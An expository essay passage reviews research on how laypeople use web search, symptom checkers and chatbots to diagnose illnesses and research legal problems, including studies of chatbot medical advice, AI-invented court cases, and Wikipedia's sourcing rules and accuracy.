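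Levine and Mehrotra report that 85.1% of laypeople kept their original diagnosis after searching, 9.6% went from wrong to right and 5.4% went from right to wrong. They counted only the last two groups as having changed their diagnosis, so the 85.1% must include anyone who swapped one wrong diagnosis for another. More people may therefore have changed their diagnosis than these figures suggest. About 19% of those who started with a wrong diagnosis ended with a right one, and about 11% of those who started with a right diagnosis ended with a wrong one. Triage accuracy barely changed, because 6.2% of all participants went from wrong to right and 6.6% went from right to wrong.

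The experiment had no control group that answered twice without searching. But a second look at the case probably explains little of the 4.2 points, since it hardly helped the physicians McKibbon and colleagues studied.

The cases were also simple. Each vignette described an illness that was not especially obscure, in fewer than 50 words of plain language. Somebody had already picked out the symptoms that mattered, which a sick person has to do alone. Harder cases would probably lower the physicians' scores too, so the 9% applies only to clearly described, fairly ordinary illnesses.

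Levine and Mehrotra found no sign that searching frightened people. Average anxiety stayed at 3.3 on a five-point scale, and people were no more likely to choose urgent care after searching. Participants' confidence also stayed the same, although it had risen sharply in the earlier experiment on health questions.

Experience with illness seems to have helped more than searching did. After adjustment for other characteristics, people in poor health were right about 16 percentage points more often than people in excellent health, and women were right about 9 points more often than men. Levine and Mehrotra suggest that women may have more contact with health care and make more decisions about relatives' care. Education made no statistically significant difference.

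People could also recognise danger without knowing its cause. Before searching, they correctly diagnosed only 40% of the emergencies but saw the need for prompt care in 87%. A daughter can know that her father should go to hospital for chest pain without knowing whether it comes from his heart or from a clot in his lung.

### Typing in symptoms or testing a hunch

Searching can help much more when someone has a distinctive problem but doesn't know its name. Kwakernaak, Eekhof and colleagues (2019), in *Patients’ Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information*, gave 155 Dutch adults one of four minor ailments to diagnose: carpal tunnel syndrome, a common form of vertigo, and two harmless skin conditions shown in photographs. The share who named the right condition rose from 11% before searching to 44% afterwards, which closed about 37% of the gap to a perfect score.

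This result differs from the American one partly because of who searched. The researchers let another 34 people skip the search because they said they recognised the condition, but only 9 of them were right. The 155 who did search mostly had no good idea of the diagnosis beforehand, so they had more room to improve. They were also members of a consumers' association and unusually well educated.

Kwakernaak and colleagues sorted people's search terms into three strategies. About two thirds of the participants searched for symptoms, such as "brown, hump, crust on skin", and half of them found the right diagnosis. Just under a quarter tested a hypothesis by searching for a particular disease, such as melanoma, and 31% were right. The rest searched within a general area, such as "skin conditions", and 33% were right.

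Searching by symptoms seems to work better on these figures, and Kwakernaak and colleagues recommend that doctors advise it. But people's strategies differed by case. About 27 of the roughly 35 people who tested a hypothesis had the same vignette, a photograph of a harmless brown growth called a seborrheic keratosis. Many of them feared skin cancer and searched for that. This was also the hardest of the four cases. Across all strategies, only 20% of people diagnosed it correctly. Once the researchers accounted for the case and other differences, strategy had no significant effect.

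People may still have done badly on this case because they searched for what they feared. Pages about melanoma show dark, irregular growths that look something like the photograph, and a reader who stops there has no reason to consider another diagnosis. Leung and Urminsky found a similar effect when people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine.

*Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, a review by Mueller, Jay and colleagues (2017), cites search engine logs in which 65% of the health searches that seemed aimed at a diagnosis used symptoms instead of the name of a condition.

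In Kwakernaak and colleagues' analysis, the quality of the websites mattered more than search strategy. Of the people who used at least one high-quality site, 64% were right, compared with 34% of those whose best site was of intermediate quality. But 52% of those who used only low-quality sites were right, so accuracy did not rise steadily with site quality. Finding the diagnosis could also have led people to better sites, because a good page about a condition is easy to find once someone knows its name.

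### Laypeople and symptom checkers on triage

Symptom checkers are websites and apps that take a person's symptoms and suggest possible diagnoses, how urgently to seek care, or both. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues, 2021) compared the checkers' advice on urgency with the judgement of 91 US adults who had no professional medical background. The participants judged 45 case vignettes by themselves. The results for 15 symptom checkers came from a 2015 audit that used the same cases with more technical wording.

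| Correct triage level | Symptom checkers | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 80.6% | 67.5% |
| Non-emergency care | 58.5% | 68.4% |
| Self-care | 30.6% | 46.7% |
| All cases | 58.0% | 60.9% |

Laypeople recognised fewer emergencies in Schmieding and colleagues' study than in Levine and Mehrotra's experiment, at least partly because the scoring was stricter. Under Levine and Mehrotra's main measure, seeing a doctor the same day could count as a correct answer for a heart attack, but Schmieding and colleagues accepted only emergency care.

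The overall scores are almost equal only because each level had 15 vignettes, whereas most people with symptoms don't have an emergency. Suppose 1,000 people have symptoms, and 50 need emergency care, 350 need a doctor but not emergency care, and 600 can look after themselves (these proportions are invented). With the accuracies in the table, laypeople would judge 55% of the cases correctly and symptom checkers only 43%.

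The symptom checkers would recognise about 40 of the 50 emergencies, and laypeople about 34. But the checkers advised emergency care in 24.7% of the self-care cases, compared with 4.1% for laypeople. Among the 600 people who needed no care, that means about 148 unnecessary emergency visits instead of 25. Whether recognising six more emergencies justifies 123 more unnecessary visits depends on how serious the emergencies are and how crowded the hospitals are, so accuracy alone can't show which advice is better.

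Accuracy also varied widely between the tools. The best symptom checker triaged 80% of its cases correctly, more than any participant. The worst, which recommended emergency care for every case, was right in 32%. Several others never recommended self-care. A person who uses only one symptom checker may therefore do much better or worse than the averages suggest, and has no easy way of knowing which. The tools have also changed since the audit, and the best one is no longer available.

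The participants did not use the symptom checkers, so the comparison can't show whether the tools improve people's decisions. Luger, Houston and Suls (2014), in *Older Adult Experience of Online Diagnosis*, gave 79 older adults a vignette to diagnose with either Google or the symptom checker on the health website WebMD. The two groups did about equally well, with 16 of 41 people correct using Google and 16 of 38 using the symptom checker.

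### Chatbots with and without their users

Large language models hold far more medical information than those early symptom checkers, and people can describe symptoms to them in ordinary words. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK that tested whether this helps. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, each giving the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. The doctors included details irrelevant to the diagnosis to reflect what a real patient would encounter.

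The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants then chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as right if at least one was on a list that four other doctors had drawn up.

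When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Given the 34.5% limit, the control group named a relevant condition in at most about 48% of cases.

The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care. Overall, about 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing and 56.3% for the models alone. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

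The experiment doesn't show how much ordinary search narrowed the gap between laypeople and doctors, because no group had to answer without help. The control group's result may also be out of date, because the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, when AI summaries were still uncommon in search results. These summaries can contain health errors.

To find where correct answers were lost, Bean and colleagues checked whether the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation.

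| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | User named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

When the models had all the facts, they named relevant conditions in about 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped them do this. On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points in conversations with users, and by at least 34 more in the users' final answers.

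### What users left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. For example, one user given the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two people described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, but a layperson may not realise that it matters.

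The chatbot was also at fault. Its advice was dangerous even without the missing detail, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis too. Other mistakes were unrelated to what users left out, such as one chatbot telling its user to call the Australian emergency number.

Google researchers tested whether a chatbot can get the missing information by asking for it in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots, all using Gemini 2.0 Flash. One chatbot left users to decide what to tell it, while the other four asked for more information, some with the standard questions doctors learn and some with questions of their own.

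The researchers measured accuracy among participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and counted a chatbot as right if that diagnosis was among its five suggestions. The four chatbots that drew out more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that didn't. Accuracy was about 78% with the standard questions and about 72% with questions the chatbot chose itself, a difference that wasn't significant.

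Much of the information that users leave out therefore seems recoverable. But some participants may have seen a doctor before they used the chatbot, and a person who already knows the diagnosis may describe the symptoms that fit it. The experiment also measured only the chatbot's suggestions, not what users concluded from them. Users still have to choose from a list of five diagnoses, of which at least four are usually wrong.

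Language models that play patients poorly predict what real people leave out. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real users did. Scenarios that were easy for the simulated participants were not reliably easier for people. These results are a reason for caution about experiments like Zhou and colleagues', which mostly used simulated non-experts.

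### Which suggestions users kept

People who had finished talking to a chatbot were in much the same position as anyone judging a supplied answer. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were on the list. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

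The same averages give a rough estimate of how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The average conversation contained about 1.5 wrong conditions, and the average final answer contained about 0.8. If all the wrong conditions in final answers came from the chatbot, users accepted a little over half of its wrong suggestions. Some were probably the users' own ideas, so the share was probably lower. When a conversation included a relevant condition, users named a relevant condition in their final answer no more than about half of the time, so they seem to have accepted right and wrong suggestions at similar rates.

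People may have left out conditions they hadn't rejected. They were asked for the conditions relevant to their choice of care, and someone who had decided to call an ambulance may have named one reason and stopped. Because a single match was enough, longer lists had an advantage, and people wrote short ones. But short lists can't explain why so many of the conditions on them were wrong.

Command R+'s responses also included a relevant condition more often than those of the other two models, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers. Seeing a relevant condition in the conversation did not ensure that users included it in their answers.

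A suggested diagnosis is hard to check because different illnesses share many symptoms. Suppose a chatbot says that a severe headache could be a migraine or a bleed around the brain. The user looks up migraine and reads that it can cause severe pain, vomiting and sensitivity to light, all of which fit. But a bleed can cause them too, so the match is little reason to prefer migraine. Comparing how quickly each kind of headache begins would be more useful, but the user has to know to look for that.

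One of Bean and colleagues' participants seems to have found a better method, which was to hold back some information and later test the chatbot's suggestions against it. A match would be real evidence, because the chatbot couldn't have fitted its diagnosis to symptoms it hadn't been given. But the method is risky if the person holds back the one symptom that shows the case is an emergency. Two other participants appeared to judge the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

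People have some sense of when they are wrong. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study were on average more confident when they chose the right level of care than when they chose the wrong one.

### Trials of newer models and different interfaces

Bean and colleagues tested three models from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them will too. A model that asks more questions should reduce the losses at the first stage. At the second stage, a clearer answer with fewer wrong suggestions might help, but a more persuasive one could lead people to accept more mistakes.

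A large Chinese trial could show how chatbots compare with ordinary search. Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* between April and July 2025. According to its registry entry, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 vignettes, listed up to three diagnoses and chose a level of care. They then used either a search engine or one of two language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, v3 or r1, and answered again. The researchers also tested 33 physicians and four models working alone on the same vignettes. The registry entry gives no results.

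The design closely resembles Levine and Mehrotra's but adds random assignment to two tools. It also provides the three scores needed to calculate how much of the gap between laypeople and physicians each tool closes.

One of its rules could favour the chatbots, however. The researchers excluded people who finished implausibly fast, defined as under three minutes in the search group but under six in the chatbot group. Someone who finished in four minutes would therefore count only if they had used a search engine. If hurried people do worse, this would raise the chatbot group's score. Comparing how much each person improved would reduce the problem but might not remove it, because people who rush may also gain less from their tool.

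*Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a trial by Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, compares a standard chatbot with a structured one. The structured chatbot is designed to address both problems that Bean and colleagues found: incomplete descriptions of symptoms and poor interpretation of the advice. The trial is still recruiting. Because it compares only chatbots, it cannot show whether people do better with the structured one than with a search engine.

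## Laypeople researching legal questions and judging legal advice

Someone who gets a threatening letter from a landlord may not think of it as a legal problem, whereas someone with a severe headache knows to look for medical information. Hagan's *The Supply and Demand of Legal Help on the Internet* cites research by Rebecca Sandefur, which found that many Americans blame their legal problems on bad luck. Those who do look for help often start online, and Catrina Denvir of University College London (UCL) tested what they learn there.

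### Students looking up their rights

Young people had better internet access than any other age group but were less likely to use the internet when they had a legal problem. In *Online and in the know?*, Denvir (2016) tested how well the internet would serve them by giving 208 students in England an imaginary housing or employment problem and recording their searches.

Denvir began with 100 UCL undergraduates from a range of subjects. According to *How successful are people at using the internet to find solutions*, an account of this phase by the British legal information website Advicenow, the students answered questions about the people in a story. Denvir asked them to take their time and treat the problem as their own. Searching significantly increased the number of questions they answered correctly.

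Stanford Law School's *Is the Internet the place for legal help?* gives some early results on housing. Before searching online, students knew little about whether a landlord can evict someone without a court order, whether the landlord's employees can remove a tenant, or what counts as breaking a lease. Afterwards they did better on all three points, but were still uncertain who may evict a tenant.

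Denvir was more cautious in the 2016 paper, concluding that reading legal information online does not directly improve people's knowledge of their rights or of how to handle a problem. Both results can be true, because a group's average can rise significantly while many of its members learn nothing. The full sample may also have included the school pupils aged 15 to 18 whom Denvir planned to test, and they may have gained less.

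The students typically searched for less than ten minutes and spent under a minute on each page. They tended to use the top result whether or not it was reliable, and some chose Yahoo Answers, where anyone could post a reply, over better sources. Some relied on American websites to answer a question about English law. Hagan adds that some were distracted by irrelevant information and tried to apply it to the problem.

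Denvir's students learned something about the law but failed to see that the person in the story urgently needed advice, and after searching they leaned more towards settling the matter informally. In Levine and Mehrotra's medical experiment, by contrast, people often recognised an emergency that they could not diagnose. Chest pain is alarming in itself, but a court deadline in a letter looks like any other date. A tenant who misses it may lose a case they could have won.

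Searching did not make the students more confident that they could deal with the problem. People who looked up health questions became much surer of their answers, but being sure of an answer is different from being confident about handling a problem. For example, a student may be sure that eviction requires a court order and still not know what to do when the landlord changes the locks.

### Why a correct rule can give the wrong answer

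A tenant's rights can change at a state border, whereas a disease has much the same symptoms from place to place. *Finding the Right Legal Information Online Is Difficult* (2020), from IAALS, an American institute that studies the legal system, describes a common way for legal searches to fail. The results seem authoritative and may even answer the question, but they come from the wrong jurisdiction, where the law is different.

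An American guide to eviction may contain no mistakes about American law, and other American guides will agree with it. Lateral reading would also confirm that a respectable organisation publishes it. The reader has to notice which place the guide covers, and Denvir's students often failed to do so.

Laws also change, so a page that was correct when it was written can be wrong a year later. Even the current law of the right country usually has exceptions, and whether one applies can depend on a fact the searcher doesn't realize is important.

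Suppose a tenant in England has a dog. Her tenancy agreement bans pets, but soon after she moved in, her landlord said the dog was fine. Now he wants her to leave because of it. A chatbot tells her that two people can change their contract by spoken agreement. She finds the same rule on several reliable English websites and concludes that the landlord's promise replaced the ban.

The general rule is correct, but her agreement also requires any change to be in writing. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held in *Rock Advertising* that such clauses are binding, so the promise probably did not change her agreement. She could not have found the clause on the web, because it is in her own copy of the agreement. To look for it there, she would have to know that a clause about written changes matters to a question about a dog. Like the man with the positive screening test, she checked everything the chatbot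 told her but did not notice what it had left out.

The example is adapted from a question that Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues put to both ChatGPT and a property lawyer in *Objection Overruled!* (2024). The lawyer said the agreement might have a clause requiring changes to be in writing. ChatGPT wrote that the landlord's spoken consent could count as a change if the tenant had evidence of it. It added that the outcome depended on the specifics of the agreement, but did not name the clause to look for.

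Even with that clause, the tenant might not lose her home. A court might hold the landlord to a promise she had relied on, and he would normally need a court order to evict her. The Renters' Rights Act 2025 also bars private landlords in England from unreasonably refusing a tenant's request to keep a pet, so advice that was right in 2024 may be out of date. A tenant in Scotland would need to research different legislation.

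### What search engines return for legal problems

Denvir's students mostly used whatever results came first, so a search engine could have prevented some of their mistakes by putting the right pages at the top. In 2019, Stanford's Legal Design Lab worked with legal aid organisations in Hawaii and Florida to see whether Google did this. Trust Magazine's *Simple Tools Can Boost Access to Online Legal Information* (2022) explains that the researchers searched for help with eviction, debt and domestic violence, using phrases that people without legal knowledge might type, such as "reasons landlord can evict".

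No court website appeared on the first page of results. Most of the government sites that appeared there were federal, even though the searches were set to particular parts of the two states. People with these problems often need local rules. Commercial sites dominated the results for eviction and debt. Nolo, which publishes legal guides and refers people to lawyers, and CreditCards.com were among the sites that appeared most often. Local legal experts thought the best information was on local court and legal aid sites.

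Counting kinds of site is only a rough test of quality, because a commercial site can be right. But a guide for readers in all 50 states tends to give the general rule, which misled the tenant with the dog. In *Does Googling Justice Work?*, Hagan and Al Haider (2023) also found low-quality information, results from the wrong jurisdiction and missing links to government and legal aid sites.

Good pages on these legal problems existed, unlike with false news stories, where reliable pages may not exist when people search. But people were unlikely to see them, partly because legal aid groups had rarely designed their sites with search engines in mind. A layperson can avoid this problem by starting from the website of a local court or legal aid organisation, much as experienced health searchers go straight to MedlinePlus. The information will then apply to the right jurisdiction, though it won't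 show the tenant which clause of her agreement to read.

People can also be wrong about who runs a site. *The User Experience of the Internet as a Legal Help Service* (Hagan, 2016) examined customer reviews of Immigration Direct, a private company that charged for access to US immigration forms. Its 102 reviews on a consumer complaints site averaged just over one star out of five. Many reviewers had found the company at the top of their Google results, taken its site for an official one and paid for forms that the government provides free. A minute of lateral reading could have prevented this mistake. The reviews don't show how common it was, because dissatisfied customers are more likely to write them.

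### Whose advice people would act on

Schneiders and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 45% of participants said they were likely to use a language model for legal advice in the future. The share ranged from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law.

They then ran three experiments, with 288 participants in total, to see how people respond to such advice. The researchers wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a British legal advice forum. They got one short answer to each from GPT-4o and another from a UK lawyer who specialised in the field.

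In the first two experiments, each participant read nine answers by ChatGPT and nine by lawyers. After each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Half of the participants in the first experiment knew who had written each answer.

| | People | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source stated | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
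| Second experiment, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people didn't know the source, they were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on a lawyer's, though only by a quarter to half a point. The difference was not significant when they knew the source.

The third experiment tested whether 110 other people could distinguish the lawyers' answers from ChatGPT's. They rated each answer from 1 ("definitely" by a language model) to 6 ("definitely" by a lawyer). Given one random answer from each source, a participant had a 59% chance of rating the lawyer's higher, compared with 50% for guessing.

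These experiments measured how willing people were to act on legal advice and whether they could recognise its source, so they provide no evidence on whether laypeople can detect legal errors. Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was correct, so people who preferred ChatGPT's answer may sometimes have preferred the better one. Someone could also recognise a lawyer's answer by its style without knowing whether the law in it was right.

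The researchers also did not ask participants to research the advice. In the first two experiments, participants typically took about 15 minutes to read and rate 20 cases, including two attention checks. That is roughly 45 seconds per case, far less time than Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had.

For some questions, the choice of adviser could change what a person did. In one case, a council had refused someone permission for a metal fence and told them to build a plain timber one. ChatGPT took the refusal to mean that the fence broke the rules, and advised complying. The lawyer wrote that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material. There are exceptions for national parks, conservation areas and listed buildings. If the lawyer was right and no exception applied, a person who followed ChatGPT's advice would have given up a fence they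 were entitled to build.

Schneiders and colleagues can't say why people preferred ChatGPT's advice. Its answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170, but used more complex language, which participants may have taken as a sign of quality. ChatGPT may also have sounded more certain, since lawyers are trained to hedge and rarely put their advice in a single paragraph. The study used only one lawyer for each of three fields, so some of the difference may be due to how those three people write.

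The high ratings overall matter at least as much as the gap between them. People who did not know whether a lawyer or a chatbot had written the advice still gave it about 7 out of 9. However, they had nothing to lose, and might be more careful if their own homes or money were at stake.

Few experiments measure how accurately laypeople answer legal questions with search or a chatbot, and Bean and colleagues' medical trial seems to have no legal counterpart from 2025 or 2026. Hagan describes most research on online legal help as small surveys and lab experiments, and contrasts it with the much larger body of work on health. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did answer questions on contract and evidence law, but exam-style questions include the facts needed to answer them, while a tenant researching her own case has to find those facts herself.

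A better test would give people pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether a tenancy agreement requires changes to be made in writing. Someone who had only found the general rule would give the same answer to both cases, while someone who understood the law would not.

### Invented cases and real ones

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent such decisions. Schneiders and colleagues describe *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer suing an airline for an injured client relied on cases that did not exist. Magesh (2025) notes in *Hallucination-Free?* that many similar incidents have followed.

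People representing themselves have made the same mistake. In the British case *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a woman appealing against a tax penalty gave the tribunal summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had won. The tribunal found that none was genuine and that an AI system had generated them. It accepted that she had been unaware of this and did not know how to check the cases on legal websites.

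In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a man representing himself before a Missouri appeal court filed a document citing 24 cases, but only two were real. He said he had paid an online consultant to prepare it. The court found that even the two real cases did not support his argument, and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the other side's costs.

A layperson can usually check whether a case exists by searching a free database of judgments for its name and reference number. Courts don't publish every decision online, so a missing case may still be real, but nine missing cases would be a clear warning. The woman in *Harber* could probably have learned to run this search in a few minutes.

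Finding out what a case decided is harder. Hagan summarises a study by Newman and Doherty in which laypeople and lawyers looked up the law in online legal databases. On average, the laypeople ran into a difficulty every four minutes and the lawyers every nine. The laypeople also completed fewer tasks. They often didn't understand how the sites were organised, and chose links at random when confused.

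Better tools may remove the errors that laypeople find easiest to check. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* reports that, in tests, two AI research tools made for lawyers gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time and a third did so more than 34% of the time. Those tools date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But a tool that cites only real cases can still describe them incorrectly, and a user who checks only that the cases exist would miss the error.

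Suppose the tenant with the dog now finds the clause about written changes. Her chatbot replies that the landlord's promise counts anyway, and cites the Court of Appeal's 2016 decision in *Rock Advertising*, which the Supreme Court overturned in 2018. She searches for the case, finds that it is real, and reads a summary confirming that the Court of Appeal accepted a spoken change to a contract despite a clause requiring writing.

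She might well discover that, because a search for the case's name is likely to bring up the later judgment too. She would have to decide whether the Supreme Court's ruling applies to her. The case was about a company that rented office space and had agreed a new payment schedule by phone or in person, whereas she rents a home and relied on a promise about a dog. A lawyer could tell her which of those differences matter, but she may not be able to work it out by reading the judgment more carefully.

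## Wikipedia's rule that every claim must have a published source

The tenant with the dog had to decide for herself whether a Supreme Court ruling applied to her landlord's promise. Wikipedia's editors, who are volunteers and don't have to show any qualifications, don't have to make that kind of decision. They check whether a reliable source has already published a statement, rather than whether it is true. For example, an editor could not write that *Rock Advertising* covers promises about pets unless a reliable source, such as a legal textbook, had already reached that conclusion.

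### What editors have to show

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a citation for every quotation and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Other statements can go without a footnote, but a reliable source for them must exist. The source must contain the information explicitly, and an editor's certainty about a fact cannot replace a source.

The burden of proof falls on whoever adds or restores a statement. A sceptic who knows nothing about the subject can therefore delete an unsourced sentence without showing that it is false. Once somebody has supplied a source in good faith, the sceptic has to name a specific problem, such as that the source is unreliable or does not support the sentence.

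Wikipedia bans original research, so editors may not combine sources to reach a new conclusion. This excludes much of the reasoning that non-experts find hardest to judge. Suppose one paper reports that a drug raises potassium, and another that high potassium can stop the heart. An editor may not then write that the drug can stop the heart. The inference might be right, but to check it, a reader would need to know how much the drug raises potassium and in which patients.

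When reliable sources disagree, editors must cover each view roughly in proportion to its prominence in those sources, which Wikipedia calls due weight. They can leave out the views of tiny minorities. An exceptional claim needs several high-quality sources. Editors also can't cite Wikipedia itself or sites that copy it, since one source would then look like two. All these tests use what Goldman calls indirect evidence, such as reputation and agreement.

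### Stricter sources for medicine

Editors writing about health must follow Wikipedia's medical sourcing guideline, *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)*, whose summary ends with "Cite reviews, don't write them." They should rely on research reviews, textbooks and statements by expert bodies, and generally avoid individual studies, which often turn out to be wrong. The guideline cites scientists at the drug company Amgen who could replicate only 6 of 53 prominent studies.

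Other facts in the same article need only ordinary sources. In the guideline's example, the claim that "Dr Foster's pills" cure everything needs medical sources, but the fact that they are purple does not.

Editors should prefer stronger types of study, such as meta-analyses of randomised trials, but they should not do their own detailed peer review. They can't reject a meta-analysis because they personally disagree with its criteria for choosing studies. This stops amateurs from dismissing good research for bad reasons, but it also stops competent editors from rejecting a meta-analysis when they correctly identify its flaws.

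### One claim from insertion to removal

Suppose an editor adds a sentence to the article on vitamin E saying that supplements help prevent prostate cancer. Researchers once thought so, and the guideline uses the same research as an example. A second editor, who knows nothing about cancer, sees that the sentence has no source and marks it "citation needed", though she could also have deleted it.

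The first editor then cites a newspaper report of an early study. The second editor can reject this too, because the guideline rules out news reports as sources for medical claims. Neither editor has needed medical knowledge so far.

A third editor finds a large trial from 2010 in which vitamin E did not reduce the risk of prostate cancer and may have increased it. Editors can mention a trial this important if they make clear that it is a single study. The first editor then finds an older review that supports the original sentence. Under the guideline, reviews rank above single studies, but a review more than about five years old may be out of date. Deciding whether the trial has made this review out of date takes some knowledge of the research.

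Later reviews reach the same conclusion as the trial, so the editors replace the original sentence with one saying that vitamin E does not decrease the risk and may increase it. If no review had appeared within a reasonable time, the guideline would have called for removing the mention of the trial as well.

Two recent reviews might also have disagreed. An editor would then have to know which view most specialists hold to give each review due weight, and the newer review is not necessarily better.

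Expertise also helps an editor tell whether a source supports a sentence. Suppose somebody changes "the risk of getting prostate cancer" to "the risk of dying from prostate cancer" and leaves the citation in place. The cited review is still reliable and about vitamin E and prostate cancer. An editor who does not know that a treatment can affect one risk without affecting the other may think the edit changes only the wording.

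### How accurate the articles are

The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy is Giles (2005), *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, a news article in *Nature*. The journal's staff asked independent scholars to review 50 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005), in Wikipedia's own newspaper, The Signpost, gives the results for 42 pairs, in which the reviewers found 162 errors in Wikipedia (3.9 per article) and 123 in Britannica (2.9 per article). Each encyclopaedia had four serious errors, according to Times Higher Education's *Wikipedia matches Encyclopaedia Britannica for science, peer review finds* (2005), and the rest included omissions and misleading statements.

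Britannica's publisher criticized the comparison in *Fatally Flawed* (2006). In a passage that Sawyer (2006) quotes in *Encyclopaedia Britannica rebuts Nature*, the publisher argued that dozens of the supposed errors were not errors and that some of the articles did not come from the encyclopaedia. Nature (2006) rejected the accusations and stood by the comparison.

The dispute affects Britannica's score more than Wikipedia's. If a hypothetical 40 of Britannica's 123 errors were not real, its average would fall to 2.0 per article, about half of Wikipedia's. But if the reviewers were too strict with Britannica, they may also have been too strict with Wikipedia. Either way, Wikipedia's volunteers had produced science articles with a few errors each, most of them minor.

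Later studies of Wikipedia's drug information found more omissions than errors. Clauson and colleagues (2008), in *Scope, Completeness, and Accuracy of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, looked up the answers to 80 questions about drugs. They found answers to 40% of the questions in Wikipedia, none of them about doses, and to 82.5% in a professional drug database. They found no factual errors in Wikipedia's answers, but 48 omissions. Kräenbring and colleagues (2014) compared German Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks and rated the articles 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete.

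Hasty and colleagues (2014) reached a less favourable result for Wikipedia's articles on ten of the most expensive medical conditions in the United States. In nine of the ten, statements differed significantly from the peer-reviewed literature. But medical papers often disagree with one another, so a statement can conflict with one of them without being wrong.

A sourcing rule is better at preventing false statements than omissions. Readers can add a "citation needed" tag only to a claim that is already in the article, so the rule doesn't help them notice a missing warning about a drug. If an article doesn't mention an interaction between a statin and an antibiotic, a reader can't assume the two are safe together.

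### Whether the citations support the sentences

A footnote is useful only if the source contains the claim. Walden, Ricci and colleagues checked this for 1,485 biographies in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025). They split the sentences into single claims and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each claim with the cited pages. In the part of the data they analysed, 26.5% of the cited claims in the main text had no support in those pages. In the opening sections, 19.3% of claims had no support in the rest of the article.

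These figures don't mean that a quarter of the claims are false. The researchers could check only free online sources, and some of the missing evidence was probably in books or behind paywalls. Editors also sometimes put one citation at the start or end of a paragraph to cover all of it. The model agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another, which was only moderately. Still, a reader who clicks on a footnote in a biography will often fail to find the claim, even though biographies contain mostly simple facts.

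*Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes SIDE, a system that finds Wikipedia citations that may not support their claims and suggests better ones. SIDE turns a sentence and its context into search queries and runs them on a collection of 134 million web pages. A second model scores how well each page, including the one already cited, supports the sentence. If a new page scores higher than the existing source, SIDE recommends it. The researchers trained the system on citations that Wikipedia's editors had chosen.

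Crowd workers compared the existing source with SIDE's suggestion for 2,016 sentences, without knowing which was which. For the tenth of existing citations that SIDE rated worst, they preferred its suggestion 70% of the time. In a smaller test with citations that SIDE rated as doubtful, Wikipedia users chose its suggestion only 26% of the time, the existing source 16% of the time, and neither about 39% of the time.

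The crowd workers also found it hard to tell whether a source supported a sentence. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.11. The researchers rechecked 136 citations in which the workers had found no evidence:

| What the recheck found | Share of the 136 citations |
|---|---|
| No evidence | 41.3% |
| Partial evidence | 18.2% |
| Full evidence, in one or more passages | 30.2% |
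| Evidence outside the saved text, such as in a video | 7.1% |
| Source behind a paywall | 3.2% |

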